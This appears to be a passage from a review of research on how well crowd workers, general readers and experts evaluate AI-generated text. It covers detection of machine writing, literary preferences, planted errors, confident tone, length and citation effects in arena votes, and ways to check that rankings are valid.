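In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) instead asked MTurk workers to decide whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was its successor, GPT-3. Short training hardly helped new groups of workers. Their accuracy was 52% after written instructions, 53% after practice with pairs of texts and 55% after practice with single examples. Only the last improvement was statistically significant, and only when stories, news and recipes were combined.

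Workers who can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text may still be able to judge its quality, since a machine's recipe may be as good as a person's. Their explanations are more worrying, because nearly twice as many of their comments were about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. GPT-3 already wrote fluently, so these features were little help in finding its faults.

### Crowds and experts on newer models

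GPT-2 often drifted from the prompt, which a reader can notice without special knowledge. Newer models make this mistake less often, so judges have to look for subtler faults.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how experts and general readers judge literary writing. Twenty-eight writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three chatbots from 2024 imitated famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers then judged pairs of passages, excluding their own, as did 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. Neither group knew which passages came from a machine.

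The two groups reached opposite conclusions about quality. The experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, and the general readers chose it about 57% of the time. The paper describes the experts' preference for human text as six- to eightfold, but its odds ratios are the squares of the ordinary odds. The experts chose the human passage between two and three times as often as the AI passage. They agreed with one another moderately, with a kappa of 0.41, while the general readers' kappa was only 0.08.

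The experts' greater agreement doesn't show that they were right. They had similar training, and they had written the human passages that were compared with the AI passages. They were also less likely to choose a passage if AI-detection software rated it as machine-written, so they may have recognised the AI style and disliked it. When the researchers trained a model on each author's books, which removed most of the detectable quirks, even the experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time.

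In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons that the same experts and 131 Prolific readers gave, apparently for the same passages. The Prolific readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. Experts more often pointed to the narrator's voice, the imagery and particular lines.

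Which passage is better written is partly a matter of taste, but knowledge can help readers judge which is closer to Wallace's style. When judging closeness to the author's style, general readers split almost evenly between prompted AI and human passages, while experts chose the AI passage about 29% of the time. The general readers may have lacked the experience to notice the differences, even with a passage by the real author in front of them.

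Workers also differed from experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025). Weighted kappa between the two groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across the aspects of empathy they rated, with a median of 0.33. But the workers generally gave higher ratings, which lowers kappa without necessarily changing which reply ranks first.

Hiring people who call themselves experts may not solve the problem. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other workers. Local students with expertise in English were right 80.8% of the time, although English wasn't their first language. The paper suggests that Prolific's description of expertise in English didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.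 A short test on the task would have been a better filter.

### Planted errors and confident answers

Researchers can measure what workers miss without relying on experts' opinions by putting errors into the texts themselves. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited them. The versions were about 100 or 50 words long, and some contained factual errors or bad English. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

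MTurk workers, each with an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 5,000 completed tasks, compared the answers in pairs. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample. The researchers turned the choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The table converts these ratings into the expected share of comparisons that a correct answer wins against one with several major errors, counting a tie as half a win.

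| Length of correct answer | Length of wrong answer | Workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| 50 words | 50 words | 55% | 76% |
| 50 words | 100 words | 42% | 69% |
| 100 words | 50 words | 71% | 87% |

Workers penalized short answers more than inaccurate ones. In their ranking, a correct answer lost 121 rating points when it was cut to half its length, but only 66 when several major errors were added. In the experts' ranking, it lost 133 points for the cut and 270 for the errors. The expert figures are rough, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

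Random clicking could partly explain why workers only weakly preferred correct answers. The researchers made everyone wait 20 seconds before answering, but that isn't long enough to read two 100-word answers carefully. But random clicking can't explain why the longer wrong answer beat the shorter correct one.

A confident tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models sound cautious or assertive. Workers on Prolific then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample.

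| Tone of the answers | Workers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, workers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so their error rates are uncertain, but the gap between their rate and the workers' for assertive answers is too large to dismiss.

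These workers weren't obviously careless. They had 100% approval ratings, and in a similar first round, workers had rated an answer to the wrong question below its rival more than 97% of the time. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking both answers for several kinds of error. Agreement on factual errors in the first round was good by the AC1 measure, at 0.64, but workers also agree when they all overlook the same error.

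An answer's length also affects how well people judge it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people were most accurate with medium-length AI answers. At every length, they were much more likely to be right when the AI was right.

### Length, layout and citations in recent votes

More recent evidence comes from websites like Chatbot Arena, where the voters are mostly volunteers instead of paid workers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. After they accounted for which model wrote each answer and for other features of the text, answers were still more likely to win if they were longer, used more bold type or had a more varied vocabulary.

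Each effect was small. A typical difference in the amount of bold type raised the odds of winning by 11%, which turns an even chance of winning into about 53%. But some models consistently use more bold type and write longer answers, so these advantages add up. When the researchers adjusted for all the measured features, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking.

This doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and bold headings may make it easier to use. The adjusted rankings didn't match outside tests of ability any better than the original did, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

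Citations are a clearer case, because an irrelevant source doesn't support a claim. In *Search Arena* (2025), public voters preferred answers with more citations, and the effect was almost as large for irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.27) as for ones that supported the claim (0.29). Researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025), a similar project for scientific questions, preferred citations that matched the claims. Length also affected their votes less (a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*).

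*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' comparisons and found no significant effect of length. The analysis also controlled for the number of citations and differences in content, which may explain why the small effect disappeared. The researchers preferred fewer citations but a wider range of sources. In a second dataset of only 169 comparisons, made by people who had doctorates or were working towards them, length had a large effect. Expertise may therefore reduce the influence of length, but not reliably.

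### How to test whether a ranking is valid

One test is to have experts rank a sample of the items. At least two experts should judge each pair independently, because their agreement with each other shows how much to expect from the workers. If the experts match each other on 75 of 100 pairs and the workers' majority matches an expert on 72, the workers do about as well as another expert would. A match on 55 would be a serious warning. The sample has to be reasonably large, since 100 pairs leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Without this test, agreement among workers could easily mislead a researcher. The summary judges that Zhang, Mille and colleagues selected agreed well with one another but, as far as a small sample could show, hardly at all with experts.

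An outside result, such as a correct answer or an exam mark, can sometimes replace expert judgment, but only if it depends mainly on the quality of the text. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a court's decision is a poor measure of a legal brief, because a strong brief can lose when the facts of the case don't favor its side.

They instead used texts of known quality. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks. When 51 lawyers compared the answers, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

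The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker ones to reverse the difference and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same fraction applies to the 66.9% result, the lawyers would have picked the better answer only about 56% of the time at equal length. This assumes that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Thoroughness is also part of good legal work, so some of the apparent length effect may be sound judgment of quality.

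The quality levels were somewhat uncertain. Another model, GPT-5.4, identified the better answer in only 69 of 100 excellent–good pairs and 67 of 100 good–intermediate pairs. Planting a specific error in an answer gives a firmer standard, provided the error isn't too obvious. A worker who rejects advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day may still miss a wrong date. The most useful test pairs, like Wu and Aji's, separate truth from style by setting a short correct answer against a long wrong one.

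Repeating part of the study with new workers tests only whether the result is stable. It would have exposed the shifts that Karpinska and colleagues saw between days. A failed repeat is strong evidence against a result, but if the new workers also prefer long answers, they will reproduce the same wrong ranking.

Researchers can also ask separate questions about accuracy, usefulness and style to learn the reasons for an overall preference, but this works only if workers can answer each question. When Wu and Aji asked workers about accuracy alone, short correct answers were rated 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which is practically a tie. Workers' overall impression of an answer can also affect their responses to the separate questions. In Hosking and colleagues' first round, workers reported more factual errors in an answer simply because it responded to a different question.

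Separate questions didn't help the lawyers either. When they scored answers against detailed lists of criteria, the higher-level answer came out ahead in 54.2% of pairs, compared with 66.9% when they chose the better answer directly. The lists may not have covered the qualities that the researchers varied. Scoring also took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a choice. Hosking and colleagues offer modest support for specific questions. They found that people who first checked answers for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely.

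### Experts disagree too

Experts often disagree with each other, which is a reason to question using them as the standard. Each lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time, no better than many of the crowd agreement figures for chatbot answers.

Experts sometimes disagree because of mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues asked two of the teachers to rescore the 60 stories whose original scores differed most. In about 20% of cases, one teacher disagreed with their own earlier score. Sometimes a teacher had missed a reference to something outside the story. After discussion, the two agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was. The researchers left out likability because they considered it too subjective.

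The crowd may be the right judge of qualities like likability. A publisher who wants to know which passage most readers will enjoy should ask readers, and preferring prose that is easy to follow isn't a mistake. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to varied taste. Careless reading could also explain it, but they didn't check by having readers judge the same pair twice. The experts could favor easy prose too. After learning that a machine had written some of the preferred passages, one admitted to having looked mainly for readability.

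A large majority of uninformed workers can't show that a drug dose is correct or that a citation supports a claim, because these are questions of fact. Even on questions of taste, workers can judge only what they have read. The literary passages were at most 450 words long, and a smooth style that pleases readers for a page may bore them over a whole novel.
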